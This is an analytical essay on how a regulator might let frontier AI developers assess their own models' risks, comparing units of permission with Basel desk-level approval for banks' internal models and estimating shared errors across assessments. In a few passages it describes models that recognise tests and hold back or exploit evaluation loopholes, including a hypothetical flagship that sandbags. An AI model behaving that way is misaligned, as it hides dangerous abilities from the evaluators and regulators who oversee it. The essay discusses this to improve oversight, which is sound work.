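# The unit of permission for AI developers' self-assessment of risk

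## What a permission to self-assess covers

A permission to self-assess is a regulator's formal, conditional and revocable decision to rely on an AI developer's own assessment of the risks its models pose. Bank regulators already do something similar when they let some banks calculate market risk with their own models, approving each trading desk (a defined group of traders or accounts) separately. No AI law appears to grant such a permission yet, but the developers of the most capable general-purpose models already test them for dangerous abilities, mostly under policies they wrote themselves. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such policies in 2025. Most of this work was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had started to require parts of it by law.

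A regulator that wanted to rely on developers' own risk assessments would have to specify what each permission covers. This is the unit of permission, and it could be one model, a group of related models, one class of harm or one way of testing. If the regulator revokes the permission, the developer loses it for the whole unit. The choice of unit determines how many applications the regulator must review, how far an error in one place casts doubt on others, and which boundaries a developer can redraw to its own advantage.

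### What the regulator would rely on

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides risk management into five stages. For the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon, the developer starts with planning, where it sets the boundaries of the system (which model, with which tools and safeguards) and decides how much risk is too much, such as a certain amount of help to a person with no laboratory training. In identification, it lists the ways the harm could happen. In analysis, it gathers evidence on likelihood and severity by running the model through sets of questions, paying specialists to try to extract dangerous help, or comparing novices who have the model with novices who don't. In evaluation, it compares the results with the criterion set in planning. Finally, in mitigation, it adds refusals, monitoring or access limits until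 it can accept the remaining risk.

International standards reserve the term "risk assessment" for the middle three stages. A regulator can't really take over only those stages, because the developer has already chosen the criterion before testing starts.

Every stage involves judgement, and an assessment can mislead even if every number in it is correct. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, and no test will catch a misuse that nobody thought of. Tests will also understate the danger unless the developer draws out the model's full ability, which is known as elicitation. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

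Suppose a law requires every model above a certain size either to pass a government test for biological risk or to carry the strictest safeguards. These default obligations apply to developers without a permission. A developer with a permission could use its own finding in place of the government's and, if it found the risk to be low, release the model with lighter safeguards. It would still owe the public the same level of safety. Instead of testing the model itself, the regulator would check the people who do, first when they apply for the permission and then for as long as they hold it.

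A permission to self-assess matters only to the extent that the default is stricter. If every developer may assess itself anyway, the regulator has nothing to grant or revoke. California is roughly in this position, because SB 53 (California, 2025) requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks under their own published frameworks and to summarise the results, with no approval step. A legislature that wanted permissions to matter would first have to write a stricter default from which developers could earn an exemption.

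Many people would object to letting AI developers assess their own risk. In September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute asked Senate leaders to have government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards and to make independent audits of models mandatory, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). A permission to self-assess can meet the first demand, since the regulator may write the standard and leave only the measuring to the developer. Without an outside check, it would fail the second, so anyone who proposes one to this audience will need to say who verifies the developer's work and how often.

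### Four choices, and one invented developer

A law can use a different unit for each of four choices: whom it regulates, what the developer must report, what the regulator approves, and what the developer loses if the regulator revokes permission. Discussions of AI regulation tend not to separate these choices.

Tarn, a hypothetical developer, has six models in two families. Heron contains a flagship model, a later update of it, a cheaper model trained on the flagship's outputs, and a version tuned for security work. Wren contains two small models from a separate training run. Tarn assesses five risk domains: biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattack, loss of control, and large-scale manipulation. It uses four methods: automated capability tests, red-team exercises (in which specialists attack the model), human trials, and reviews of the logs from internal use.

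Tarn's regulator could regulate the company as a whole because its revenue and spending pass a threshold. It could also require a report on each of the six models. It could approve Tarn's assessments by domain, so that Tarn holds a permission for biological weapons but none for cyberattack. If the biological assessments of the Heron models then proved faulty, it could withdraw the permission for those four models and keep it for Wren. These choices use four different units (company, model, domain and family) without contradicting each other, so you can infer almost nothing about the unit of approval from the fact that a law applies to companies of a certain size.

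The last two choices would normally match, and the definition of a unit assumes that they do. They differ in the Tarn example, because the regulator grants permission by domain but revokes it by domain and family together. A rule of that kind needs to specify both units. Otherwise Tarn and its regulator will be arguing during an incident about what a revocation covers.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill pending in the US House of Representatives, applies its provisions to different units. It would regulate developers and require a report on each new or substantially modified model. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the government would license independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that check a developer's risk management. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a single model in an emergency. Approval would therefore go to a third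 party, while the developer could lose the use of a model that nobody had approved.

### The candidate units and the tests for comparing them

There are four serious candidates for the unit of permission. A permission for a model covers one version of that model, with its specific training, tools and safeguards. A permission for a model family covers models similar enough in origin, design and behaviour that evidence about one can apply to another. A permission for a risk domain covers one class of harm, such as cyberattack, across all of a developer's models. A permission for an assessment method covers a repeatable procedure for estimating risk, such as a human trial, wherever the developer uses it. A regulator could also approve a whole company, or attach company-wide conditions to any of the four.

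With six models and five domains, Tarn has 30 pairs of model and domain to assess. The units divide those 30 assessments very differently.

| Unit | Permissions Tarn needs | Assessments affected if Tarn loses one |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6 | 5 |
| Model family | 2 | 20 (Heron) or 10 (Wren) |
| Risk domain | 5 | 6 |
| Assessment method | 4 | up to 30, each losing one kind of evidence |

Administration is the first thing to compare: how much work each unit makes for the regulator. The counts in the table are only a start, because permissions differ in how often they come up for decision. If Tarn updates every model four times a year and each update needs a fresh permission, the regulator faces 24 model decisions a year. The number of methods stays at four. With five developers of Tarn's size, the totals are 120 model decisions a year and 20 method permissions. (A method permission probably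 takes far longer to examine, so the true gap in workload is smaller than six to one.)

Capacity matters because a check that the regulator can't complete tends to become a formality. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made this point about a proposed framework that would require models to be evaluated before release by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline the developer could ship anyway. The requirement would therefore bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Permissions for single models would have the same problem, and a regulator with a backlog would have to either delay releases or approve applications it had barely read.

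A unit should also match the sources of error, so that revoking a permission removes the faulty assessments and no others. Suppose Tarn's capability tests stop every model too early, making all the scores too low, and the regulator notices this in one Heron model. If it revokes the permission for that model, 25 assessments with the same flaw remain in force. If it revokes the permission for the Heron family, it discards sound red-team results along with the bad scores, and the Wren models' equally bad scores remain. Revoking the permission for capability tests would remove all the bad scores and keep the red-team results.

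A different example supports the opposite conclusion. Suppose that the Heron flagship has learned to recognise tests and hold back, and that the Wren models have not. The fault then lies in one model, and perhaps in its relatives, so revoking the method would take good evidence away from Wren. Both faults are shared errors, meaning mistakes that affect several assessments at once because the assessments have something in common, but what they have in common differs. Which unit works better depends on which kind of error is more frequent and more dangerous in practice, which the Tarn example can't show.

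Whatever the unit of permission, a developer could gain by stretching its boundaries. It might call a new model an update of an old one, or include a distantly related model in an approved family. It might classify an awkward risk under a domain where it already holds a permission, or keep the name of an approved test while changing what the test does. It therefore matters who sets the boundaries. California requires a new report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified" model, but leaves each large developer to describe in its own framework how it decides that a modification is substantial. That discretion is tolerable when it affects only whether a developer must publish a report, but it would be a much bigger weakness if it determined whether the developer needed a new permission. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would instead have a Commerce Department official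 set the criteria by regulation.

### The law in December 2026

Current American laws mainly require disclosure. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish one framework for all its frontier models and review it at least once a year. It must also report on each new or substantially modified model by the time of deployment, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use. Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as closely related statutes. The Illinois bill passed this year, shortly before the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compared state laws with an early federal draft. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), which reviews state bills through June, reports that the most demanding proposals had failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry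 practice had become law.

The EU AI Act is also binding law. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate their models and assess and mitigate those risks, and under the Act's original timetable the European Commission could enforce these duties from August 2026. The accompanying Code of Practice is voluntary, and a developer can cite its adherence to the Code to show compliance with the Act. This is closer to official reliance than anything in California, but it is not a permission, because the Commission makes no separate, revocable decision to trust a particular developer's assessments.

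In Washington everything is still a bill or a proposal. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, has sponsors from both parties. It went to committee on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page showed it pending in House Energy and Commerce in September. The July text has three tiers of developer:

- A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It must publish a report on each new or substantially modified model it deploys.
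- A large frontier developer has also had, over the preceding 36 months, revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion. It adds a published framework and a yearly independent audit.
- A very large frontier developer has passed $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending over the same period. It must also retain an IVO.

These details may change. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow. In the July version, the closest thing to a permission is the IVO's licence, which depends on a plan of methods and which the government can revoke. But the verifier holds that licence, and it gives no formal standing to the developer's own assessment.

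The Senate is further behind. Negotiators there discussed a duty of care for developers and a government power to block unsafe models, which companies could contest in court, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. One version would let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). A regulator that reviewed such proof would come closer to relying on self-assessment. But the negotiators had published no text, and the talks had stalled by 29 September, as Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

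Other proposals lean towards outside testing. Senator Maria Cantwell's October framework calls for federal standards and continuous testing by government and third parties, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would have government check developers first, then gradually hand that work over to private assurers it has approved. A more detailed plan, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), would eventually assign one accredited verifier to each risk domain. That plan already uses the domain as a unit, though for dividing work among verifiers.

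Any of these could return in a different form next year. Democrats are set to control both chambers of Congress from January, as Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. Bills the outgoing Congress has not passed, including the FRONTIER Act, will lapse.

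## How bank regulators moved from whole-bank to desk-level approval

Banks must fund part of their trading with shareholders' money, so that losses fall on owners before they reach depositors or taxpayers. A bank can calculate how much of this capital it needs using a formula written by regulators, known as the standardised approach, or it can ask its supervisor for permission to use its own risk models. The models usually produce a lower figure, so it costs the bank money if the supervisor withdraws permission.

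The rules for both kinds of approval come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a forum of central banks and supervisors. Its standards have no legal force in a country until that country writes them into its own law. Under the rules that followed the 2007–09 financial crisis, supervisors still granted and removed permission to use internal models for a whole bank, according to the Committee's *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019). Under the current standard, they do so mainly by trading desk.

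### Why the unit shrank

The crisis showed that many banks' models had underestimated their losses. Supervisors could withdraw those banks' permission to use models, but this was hard to do in practice. The standardised formula that a bank would have to use instead gave almost no credit for hedges (positions that offset one another) unless they matched nearly perfectly. A bank with a large, well-hedged trading business could therefore face an enormous increase in required capital on the day it lost its models. *Fundamental review of the trading book*, a 2013 consultation paper from the Basel Committee, conceded that this gap could leave supervisors "without a credible option of removing model permission" when a model performed badly.

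The difficulty of withdrawing permission was a stated reason for the reform, but it's less clear that it was the main reason for choosing a smaller unit. The Basel Committee blamed the difficulty on the gap between the two capital figures, and most of its remedies addressed that gap. It redesigned the formula to respond better to actual risk, and it proposed that every bank calculate and publish the standardised figure for every desk, whether or not the bank used models. The Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2012) had already listed more granular approval among its measures against model risk, the danger that a model is wrong. The 2013 paper added that desk-level approval would let regulators revoke models for particular activities without moving the entire trading book onto the formula. The Committee also expected closer scrutiny of each desk to expose models that treat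 similar instruments, such as a bond and a default swap on the same company, as if their prices always moved together.

In the final standard, the Basel Committee's *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2016), the power to remove permission from individual desks moved to the top of the list of changes.

A hypothetical bank with 40 desks of equal size needs $1 billion of capital under its models, or $2.5 billion under the formula. If the supervisor revokes permission to use models for the whole bank, the bank must find another $1.5 billion. Revoking it for one desk would require only about $37.5 million more, a penalty small enough for the supervisor to threaten credibly.

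An AI regulator would face the same problem with any permission that covered everything a developer makes. It could make each permission cover less, as the Committee did, or narrow the gap between the obligations of developers with a permission and those without one. Narrowing the gap is harder for AI. The Committee could do it by making its formula more accurate, which softened the effect of losing approval for a model and arguably improved the formula too. If a legislature softens the default obligations on AI developers just to make revocation less disruptive, it also weakens the rules for developers who never had a permission.

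### How a desk earns and keeps its permission

The supervisor first assesses the bank as a whole. Under the general provisions of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, it must be satisfied with the bank's staff, its bank-wide risk model and the independence of its risk control unit. A bank that fails this assessment must use the formula for everything. Otherwise, it nominates the desks for which it wants permission and explains its choices in writing. The bank may not leave out a desk to get a lower capital requirement under the formula, and it must wait at least a year before nominating any desk it left out.

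Each nominated desk then has to pass two tests, which the bank repeats every quarter. Within an approved desk, the bank can model only the risk factors, such as exchange rates or share prices, that have enough real market prices behind them. It must use a separate stress calculation for the rest. Banks can't use their models for securitisations, which bundle loans into tradable securities and caused heavy losses in the crisis.

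The backtesting chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* sets the thresholds for the desk tests. Backtesting compares past forecasts with what then happened. Each day the desk's model forecasts a loss that the next day's result should exceed only one time in 100 (the 99th percentile), and a smaller loss that it should exceed one time in 40 (the 97.5th). A day when the loss exceeds the forecast is an exception. Over 250 trading days, roughly a year, an accurate model should have two or three exceptions at the 99th percentile and about six at the 97.5th. A desk fails if it has more than 12 at the 99th or more than 30 at the 97.5th, nearly five times the expected number in each case.

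The bank counts exceptions twice, once using the desk's actual losses and once using the losses it would have made by holding the previous day's positions unchanged, and uses the higher count. A day with missing data also counts as an exception, so the desk has no incentive to withhold the figures for a bad day.

A model could pass backtesting by exaggerating every risk, or by luck. The profit-and-loss attribution test therefore checks whether the model includes the things that actually move the desk's results. It uses two figures for each day. Hypothetical profit and loss comes from the bank's main pricing systems, with positions held still. Risk-theoretical profit and loss comes from the risk model, which is usually simpler and leaves some factors out. The bank compares the two series over 250 days, using two statistics:

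- **Spearman correlation.** The bank ranks the 250 days from worst to best in each series, then calculates the correlation between the two sets of ranks. A value of 1 means that both series put the days in exactly the same order.
- **Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance.** For any given result, such as a loss of $1 million, the bank finds the share of days in each series that were that bad or worse. The KS distance is the largest difference between the two shares at any level of profit or loss. Each day is worth 0.004, so a distance of 0.12 means a gap of 30 days.

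Each statistic detects an obvious fault that the other would miss. Comparing ranks would miss a model that made every gain and loss half its true size, and comparing distributions would miss one that produced gains and losses of the right size on the wrong days.

| Zone | Correlation and KS distance | Consequence for the desk |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Correlation above 0.80 and KS below 0.09 | Keeps its model |
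| Amber | Neither green nor red | Keeps its model, with a capital surcharge |
| Red | Correlation below 0.70 or KS above 0.12 | Moves to the standardised approach |

A hypothetical desk that trades government bonds has five exceptions at the 99th percentile and 11 at the 97.5th, so it passes backtesting. Its correlation is 0.86, well within the green zone. But its risk model ignores small price differences between similar bonds, so the modelled results cluster too closely around zero. The pricing systems show 60 days with a loss of $1 million or more, while the risk model shows 34. If that 26-day gap is the largest at any profit or loss level, the KS distance is 0.104, which puts the desk in the amber zone.

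A second desk trades share options. It has three exceptions at the 99th percentile and seven at the 97.5th, almost exactly what a perfect model would produce. Its model leaves out changes in implied volatility, the market's estimate of future price swings, which matter a great deal for options. Over the year, the modelled gains and losses are about the right size, so the KS distance is only 0.06. But they fall on the wrong days, which lowers the correlation to 0.64, and the correlation alone puts the desk in the red zone. The desk must use the formula until it scores green, not just amber, on both statistics and has met the backtesting limits over the past 12 months.

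The options desk had the better record on losses. A supervisor who looked only at outcomes would have let it keep its permission and might have surcharged the bond desk instead.

### The bank-wide conditions

The rules also require the bank to backtest its bank-wide model at the 99th percentile. Up to four exceptions in 250 days have no consequence. With five to nine, the bank's capital requirement rises, and with ten or more the supervisor either raises it further or withdraws approval of the model. This is stricter than the desk test, which a desk can pass with 12 exceptions. One justification is that a large bank runs dozens of desk tests at once, so tight limits would fail many sound desks by chance.

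Gains on one desk can also offset losses on another, or losses on several desks can add up. Forty desks could each stay within their limits while all losing money on the same few days, and only a bank-wide test would show that.

At least 10% of a bank's total market risk requirement must also come from desks that qualify for models, and the bank checks this every quarter. Presumably the rule stops a bank from keeping its status as an approved modeller by qualifying only one or two easy desks. It also brings back some of the problem that desk-level approval was supposed to solve, because a supervisor may hesitate to withdraw approval from one failing desk if every other desk would then lose its model too. Suppose a bank's total requirement is $2 billion, and approved desks account for $240 million of it, or 12%. A desk that accounts for $60 million fails its test, and the formula puts its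 requirement at $100 million. If the desks' requirements simply add up, approved desks now account for $180 million out of $2.04 billion, just under 9%. The bank falls below the minimum, and all its remaining approved desks lose their models.

The 10% rule and the bank-wide backtest address different weaknesses of small units, but both show that the Committee didn't trust desk permissions on their own. For the same reason, an AI regulator that approved single models or domains would probably want some test of the developer as a whole.

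### Credit risk and insurance

Market risk is a small part of most banks' business. For the bigger risk that borrowers won't repay, banks can ask to use internal ratings, which estimate how likely a borrower is to default, how much the borrower would owe at that point and how much the bank would lose. Regulators approve these ratings by asset class, such as loans to companies or home buyers, and by rating system, which is the set of methods and data a bank uses to grade a certain kind of borrower. The EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, which is binding law, requires permission for each exposure class and each rating system.

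Under older Basel rules, a bank that adopted internal ratings for part of its lending was expected to extend them, over time, to all its important asset classes. The final Basel III standard of December 2017 dropped that expectation. A bank that models part of an asset class should still extend the model to the rest of that class, but it can now model its mortgages and leave its company loans on the formula indefinitely. Here too, the unit of permission became smaller. It is now the asset class, a natural unit because each class covers one kind of borrower.

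The same reform also restricted which asset classes banks could model. In March 2016 the Committee proposed to ban internal ratings for loans to banks and other financial institutions, for companies with assets above €50 billion, and for shares, according to Central Banking's *Basel Committee restricts bank options for internal modelling*. The GlobalCapital column *Basel isn't trying to fix bank models, it wants them gone* objected that supervisors could already reject models they didn't believe, and that a floor under the models' results might leave banks with no reason to maintain them. The final rules were less strict. They ended modelling for shares, but for loans to banks and large companies they let lenders keep estimating the chance of default, though not the size of the loss. A regulator can therefore withdraw permission for one class of risk, or for one part of the calculation, from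 every firm at once. That makes sense where there is too little data for even a competent firm to model the risk well.

Insurers in the EU have more choice over what a permission covers. Under the Solvency II directive, which is also binding law, an insurer can apply to use a partial internal model. The model may cover one or more types of risk, such as natural catastrophes, and may apply to the whole company or only to certain major business units. A standard formula covers the rest. For example, an insurer with unusual exposure to Atlantic hurricanes could model that risk itself, because a formula designed for the average European insurer fits its exposure badly. It could still use the formula for its life insurance business.

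This is the closest of the three regimes to the choice facing the regulator of Tarn, the invented developer with two model families and five risk domains. The regulator could grant Tarn a permission for cyber risk in the Heron family alone and apply the default obligations everywhere else. But a firm that can choose where to use its own risk model will tend to use it where it leads to lighter requirements, and each of the three regimes has had to guard against this.

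| Regime | What the supervisor approves | Limit on selective use |
|---|---|---|
| Market risk (Basel standard) | A trading desk, within an approved bank | The bank can't exclude a desk because the formula is cheaper |
| Credit risk (Basel standard and EU law) | A rating system, within an asset class | The bank should extend its model across the asset class |
| Insurance (EU law) | A type of risk, a business unit, or a combination | The insurer must justify the limited scope and needs consent to go back to the formula |

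### What the smaller unit cost

Desk-level approval requires a test that works on every desk, and the Committee needed several attempts to write one. The 2016 standard defined the attribution test in two contradictory ways. The appendix version ran a reduced set of risk factors through the bank's main pricing systems. The glossary version compared those systems with the separate risk model. Most of the large banks interviewed for Risk.net's *The P&L attribution mess* (2016) expected the glossary version to be harder to pass. Regulators told banks in a March conference call that the glossary was correct, but the regulators were still arguing about the details seven months after the standard was published.

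The banks had an interest in an easier test, but some of their complaints were hard to dismiss. A bank might calculate its Asian desks' results at the end of the Asian day and its global risk figures at the end of the American one. Its trading and risk systems might buy market data from different suppliers. One bank's head of risk analytics told Risk.net that a desk could fail for reasons unrelated to the quality of its modelling, and that a bank might have to abandon a more prudent risk model to match its traders' systems. The test's original statistics made the problem worse by dividing the unexplained part of a desk's results by the variability of those results. A well-hedged desk's results barely vary, so even a trivial discrepancy could produce a very large ratio.

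The Basel Committee accepted much of this in *Revisions to the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2018). It proposed the Spearman correlation and two candidates for the second statistic, of which it later kept the KS distance. It also replaced monthly samples with a full year of data, let banks align the timing and sources of their inputs under certain conditions, and added the amber zone so that a desk wouldn't swing abruptly between models and formula. Desk-level approval was itself meant to prevent such jumps, and it had done so for the bank as a whole, but individual desks still faced them.

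Under the Basel Committee's *Definition of trading desk*, the bank proposes its desks and the supervisor approves them. A desk needs a clear business strategy, a head trader (or two, with properly divided roles), its own risk limits and a reporting line to senior management. Each trading account belongs to only one desk. A bank may assign a trader to several desks if it has good business reasons, but not just to improve its chances in the tests. The 2016 version required one head trader per desk and one desk per trader. The Committee relaxed both rules after finding that they could conflict with how banks organise themselves.

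These rules tie the unit to arrangements such as pay, budgets and accounts, which a bank would find awkward to change just to suit a regulator. A bank could still propose a broad desk to hide a badly modelled product among well-modelled ones, so supervisors can ask for narrower desks. AI developers have less to anchor a boundary, because they can rename a model or call it an update with almost no effort.

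The expense also affects how many banks apply. Risk.net's *Models could lose appeal under new trading book rules* reported that panellists at a London conference expected fewer applications if the new rules meant more work and higher capital. This was an early forecast by people with a stake in the outcome. But many desks would have had good reason to keep their permission. Industry estimates in 2016 put capital under the new formula at between two and 6.2 times its existing level, against 1.5 times with approved models, so losing permission could have multiplied a desk's requirement by 1.3 to four. The Committee later reduced the formula's risk weights for interest rates and currencies, which made giving up models cheaper. Its 2019 impact estimate assumed that banks would keep the same scope of permission, so it doesn't show how many would drop out.

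A fall in applications wouldn't necessarily mean that the reform had failed, because regulators said in 2012 that they wanted to "reduce the reliance" on banks' models, according to Risk.net's *Regulators should be careful what they wish for on FRTB*. An AI regulator that hoped permissions would encourage better risk assessment would have more reason to see low take-up as a failure.

Desk-level approval also has little track record yet. The Committee first set a start date of January 2019, then moved it to 2022 and finally to 2023. Canada and Japan had introduced the new market risk rules by spring 2024. The EU postponed its own version for a second time in 2025, to January 2027, and British regulators proposed that year to delay the internal-model part until January 2028. American regulators published a proposal in July 2023 and had not finalised it by the end of 2025. On the EU's timetable,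 desk-level approval will arrive almost 15 years after the Committee first suggested it. The case for it still rests mostly on reasoning about what supervisors will dare to do, with little evidence from practice.

### What doesn't carry over to AI

Trading desks produce a result every day. If a desk's model puts the chance of a certain daily loss at one in 100 when the true chance is one in ten, the desk can expect 25 exceptions in a year and will probably fail backtesting after about six months. Suppose Tarn also errs by a factor of ten, putting the yearly chance that a Heron model helps someone carry out a mass-casualty attack at one in 10,000 when the true chance is one in 1,000. There is still a 99% chance that ten years will pass without such an attack, and the regulator will then have learned almost nothing about which number was right.

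For banks too, a year of daily results can test a forecast of the worst day in 100 but is little help in testing a forecast of a once-in-a-generation crisis. The Basel Committee criticised older models for ignoring losses with less than a 1% chance of occurring. It now bases capital requirements on expected shortfall, the average of the worst 2.5% of outcomes, measured for a period of severe market stress. Supervisors still backtest the simpler daily forecast, so they check the model on ordinary bad days and hope it also holds in a crisis. If many sound models at different banks fail together in a crisis, the Committee allows supervisors, in the most exceptional circumstances, to let the affected desks keep their permission while they update their models.

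The attribution test looks more promising for AI because it compares a simple model with a fuller one and can be run before any disaster occurs. A regulator could similarly ask whether a developer's cheap automated tests rank its models in the same order as expensive human trials. But Tarn has only six models to rank, compared with 250 days in the Basel test, so the two rankings could easily match by chance.

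The 10% rule also works because every desk's capital requirement is in dollars or euros, so a supervisor can add them up. Nobody has an accepted way to add a biological risk to a cyber risk and check that approved assessments cover a tenth of the total. And when a desk loses approval to use its risk model, the bank can hold more capital to compensate, whereas an AI developer can't take back model weights it has already published.

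Finally, banks calculate the standardised capital requirement alongside their own figure, so a supervisor can apply it right away to a desk that fails. If Tarn's default obligation were a government test for biological risk that took three months to run, the regulator would have to choose between suspending a model that people were using and relying on an assessment it no longer trusted. To avoid that choice, it would need to run the test on Tarn's models from time to time even while the permission was in good standing, which would give up some of the savings that made the permission attractive.

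## How errors are shared between assessments

If Tarn's regulator finds that one of the company's assessments was wrong, it has to decide which of the others to doubt, and the answer depends on where the error came from.

One simple way to represent this is to treat the error as a sum. Take an assessment to mean one model, tested in one risk domain by one method, and its error to be the gap between the result and what a perfect assessment would have found. Then:

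error = developer + family + model + domain + method + interactions + chance

An interaction is an error that only a particular combination produces, as when a method works on one family but not another. With six models, five domains and four methods, Tarn makes 120 assessments if it applies every method to every model in every domain. The table gives an example fault for each part and, in the last column, that part's contribution to the variance of the errors (how widely they spread). The percentages are illustrative.

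| Part | Example fault | Tarn assessments affected | Share of error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Testers get too little time with every model | 120 | 10% |
| Family | Testers use a style of prompt that doesn't suit Heron models | 80 | 10% |
| Model | The flagship holds back when it recognises a test | 20 | 10% |
| Domain | Testers overestimate how hard it is to buy laboratory equipment | 24 | 10% |
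| Method | The program that scores capability tests rejects correct answers | 30 | 40% |
| Interactions and chance | The program rejects only long answers, which only Heron models give | 20 | 20% |

If the parts vary independently, the correlation between the errors of two assessments equals the share of variance they have in common. Suppose Tarn uses capability tests to assess a Heron model for cyberattack and a Wren model for biological weapons. The errors share the developer and method parts, so their correlation is 0.5. If Tarn uses a red-team exercise for the Wren model instead, the errors share only the developer part, and the correlation falls to 0.1.

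### How far doubt should spread

Suppose the capability test of the Heron flagship understated the model's cyber ability by 10 points. Until someone finds the cause, the regulator's best guess is that each part contributed in proportion to its variance, with 4 points from the method, 1 from the developer, and so on. The regulator should therefore expect the Wren capability test to be about 5 points too low, and a red-team result for the same Wren model to be about 1 point too low. If engineers then trace the whole error to the scoring program, all 30 capability tests are probably about 10 points too low, and this fault gives no reason to doubt the other 90 assessments.

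A fault found in one assessment should cast doubt on every other assessment that shares the faulty part. The same reasoning suggests that a regulator should review permissions at the level where most error arises, because a check there can remove the most error. In the example, that level is the method.

The percentages don't quite settle which source of error deserves more attention, though. Fixing one method removes 40% of the error variance from 30 assessments, while fixing the developer part removes 10% from all 120. The total reduction is the same, so the smaller error can deserve as much attention as the larger one. Variance also doesn't distinguish overstated risks from understated ones, and a regulator should worry much more about the understated ones.

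### Estimating the parts

Psychologists can split up scores like this with generalizability theory. Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser introduced it in 1963, and it became a standard tool in educational testing. When several examiners mark pupils' essays on several topics, a mark depends on the pupil, the examiner, the topic and the combinations of these. The theory estimates how much of the variation in marks comes from each.

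*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial for researchers who use AI models to grade language learners, explains the main choices. The researcher first picks the object of measurement, which is what the scores should tell apart (here, the learners' responses). The researcher then picks the facets, which are the conditions that could reasonably have been different, such as the prompt or the grading model. A generalizability study then estimates a variance for each facet and interaction. The researcher can use these variances to predict how reliable another design would be, such as one with two graders instead of one.

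The arithmetic starts by comparing scores across models and tests. For example, model A might score 60 on one test and 40 on another, while model B scores 50 and 30. The models differ by 10 points on both tests and the tests differ by 20 points for both models, so there is no interaction between model and test. If B had scored 30 and 50, the better model would depend on the test, and most of the variation in scores would be interaction.

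The theory also separates relative error, which can change the order of the models, from absolute error, which also includes shifts that raise or lower every score together. Small relative error is enough for a leaderboard, but a permission also requires small absolute error, because the regulator has to know whether a risk is below a limit. A test that makes every model look 20 points weaker doesn't change their ranking, but it could make a risk above the limit appear to be below it. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam et al., 2026) applied the theory to benchmarks for AI agents and found the scores substantially less reliable than the rankings.

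An important limitation is that the theory splits up scores, while a regulator wants to split up errors. If one model scores higher than another under every condition in the study, the difference counts as real under the theory. If every method understates the risk by the same amount, the data will not show it. Estimating errors would require repeating at least a sample of the assessments with a much better method and treating those results as the truth.

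### How much evidence 24 assessments contain

Shared error makes a thick file of results less informative than it looks. Suppose a developer submits *n* assessments, their errors all have the same variance, and each pair of errors has correlation *r*. The variance of their average is then the variance of a single assessment multiplied by (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) / *n*. For independent assessments the multiplier would be just 1 / *n*. Comparing the two gives the number of independent assessments that would be equally precise:

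effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Twenty-four assessments whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 carry as much information as 24 / (1 + 23 × 0.5), or about 1.9, independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, they carry as much as 24 / 3.3, or about 7.3. If a single assessment is typically off by 10 points, the average of 24 independent ones would be off by about 2 points. That average would be off by 3.7 points at a correlation of 0.1 and by 7.2 points at 0.5.

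More assessments of the same kind barely help. As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1 / *r*, which is 2 at a correlation of 0.5 and 10 at 0.1. At a correlation of 0.5, another 24 assessments would raise the effective number from 1.92 to 1.96. The developer would do better to bring in a different method or an outside team, which might lower the correlation.

The formula describes averages, but a regulator also needs to know about each model separately. It is mainly useful here as a warning against counting 24 agreeing results as 24 separate confirmations.

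The same mistake can happen inside a single test. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) analysed an example in which an agent attempted 20 tasks 20 times each. Treating the 400 attempts as independent gave a standard error of 0.025. Allowing for there being only 20 tasks gave 0.073, so the 400 attempts were worth fewer than 50 independent ones.

### The opposite danger of small units

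Very small units could let a regulator revoke exactly the assessments that share a fault, but reviewing many units separately also creates more chances for false alarms. Suppose a regulator reviews 40 sound units, and each review has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. If the alarms are independent, the chance of no false alarms is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. The chance of at least one is therefore about 87%, and the regulator should expect an average of two per round.

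A developer could make the reviews harder to fail. To bring the overall chance of a false alarm down to 5%, each review would need a false alarm rate of about 0.13%. But if results follow a normal distribution, a fault that the original review would catch 80% of the time would then be caught only about 30% of the time.

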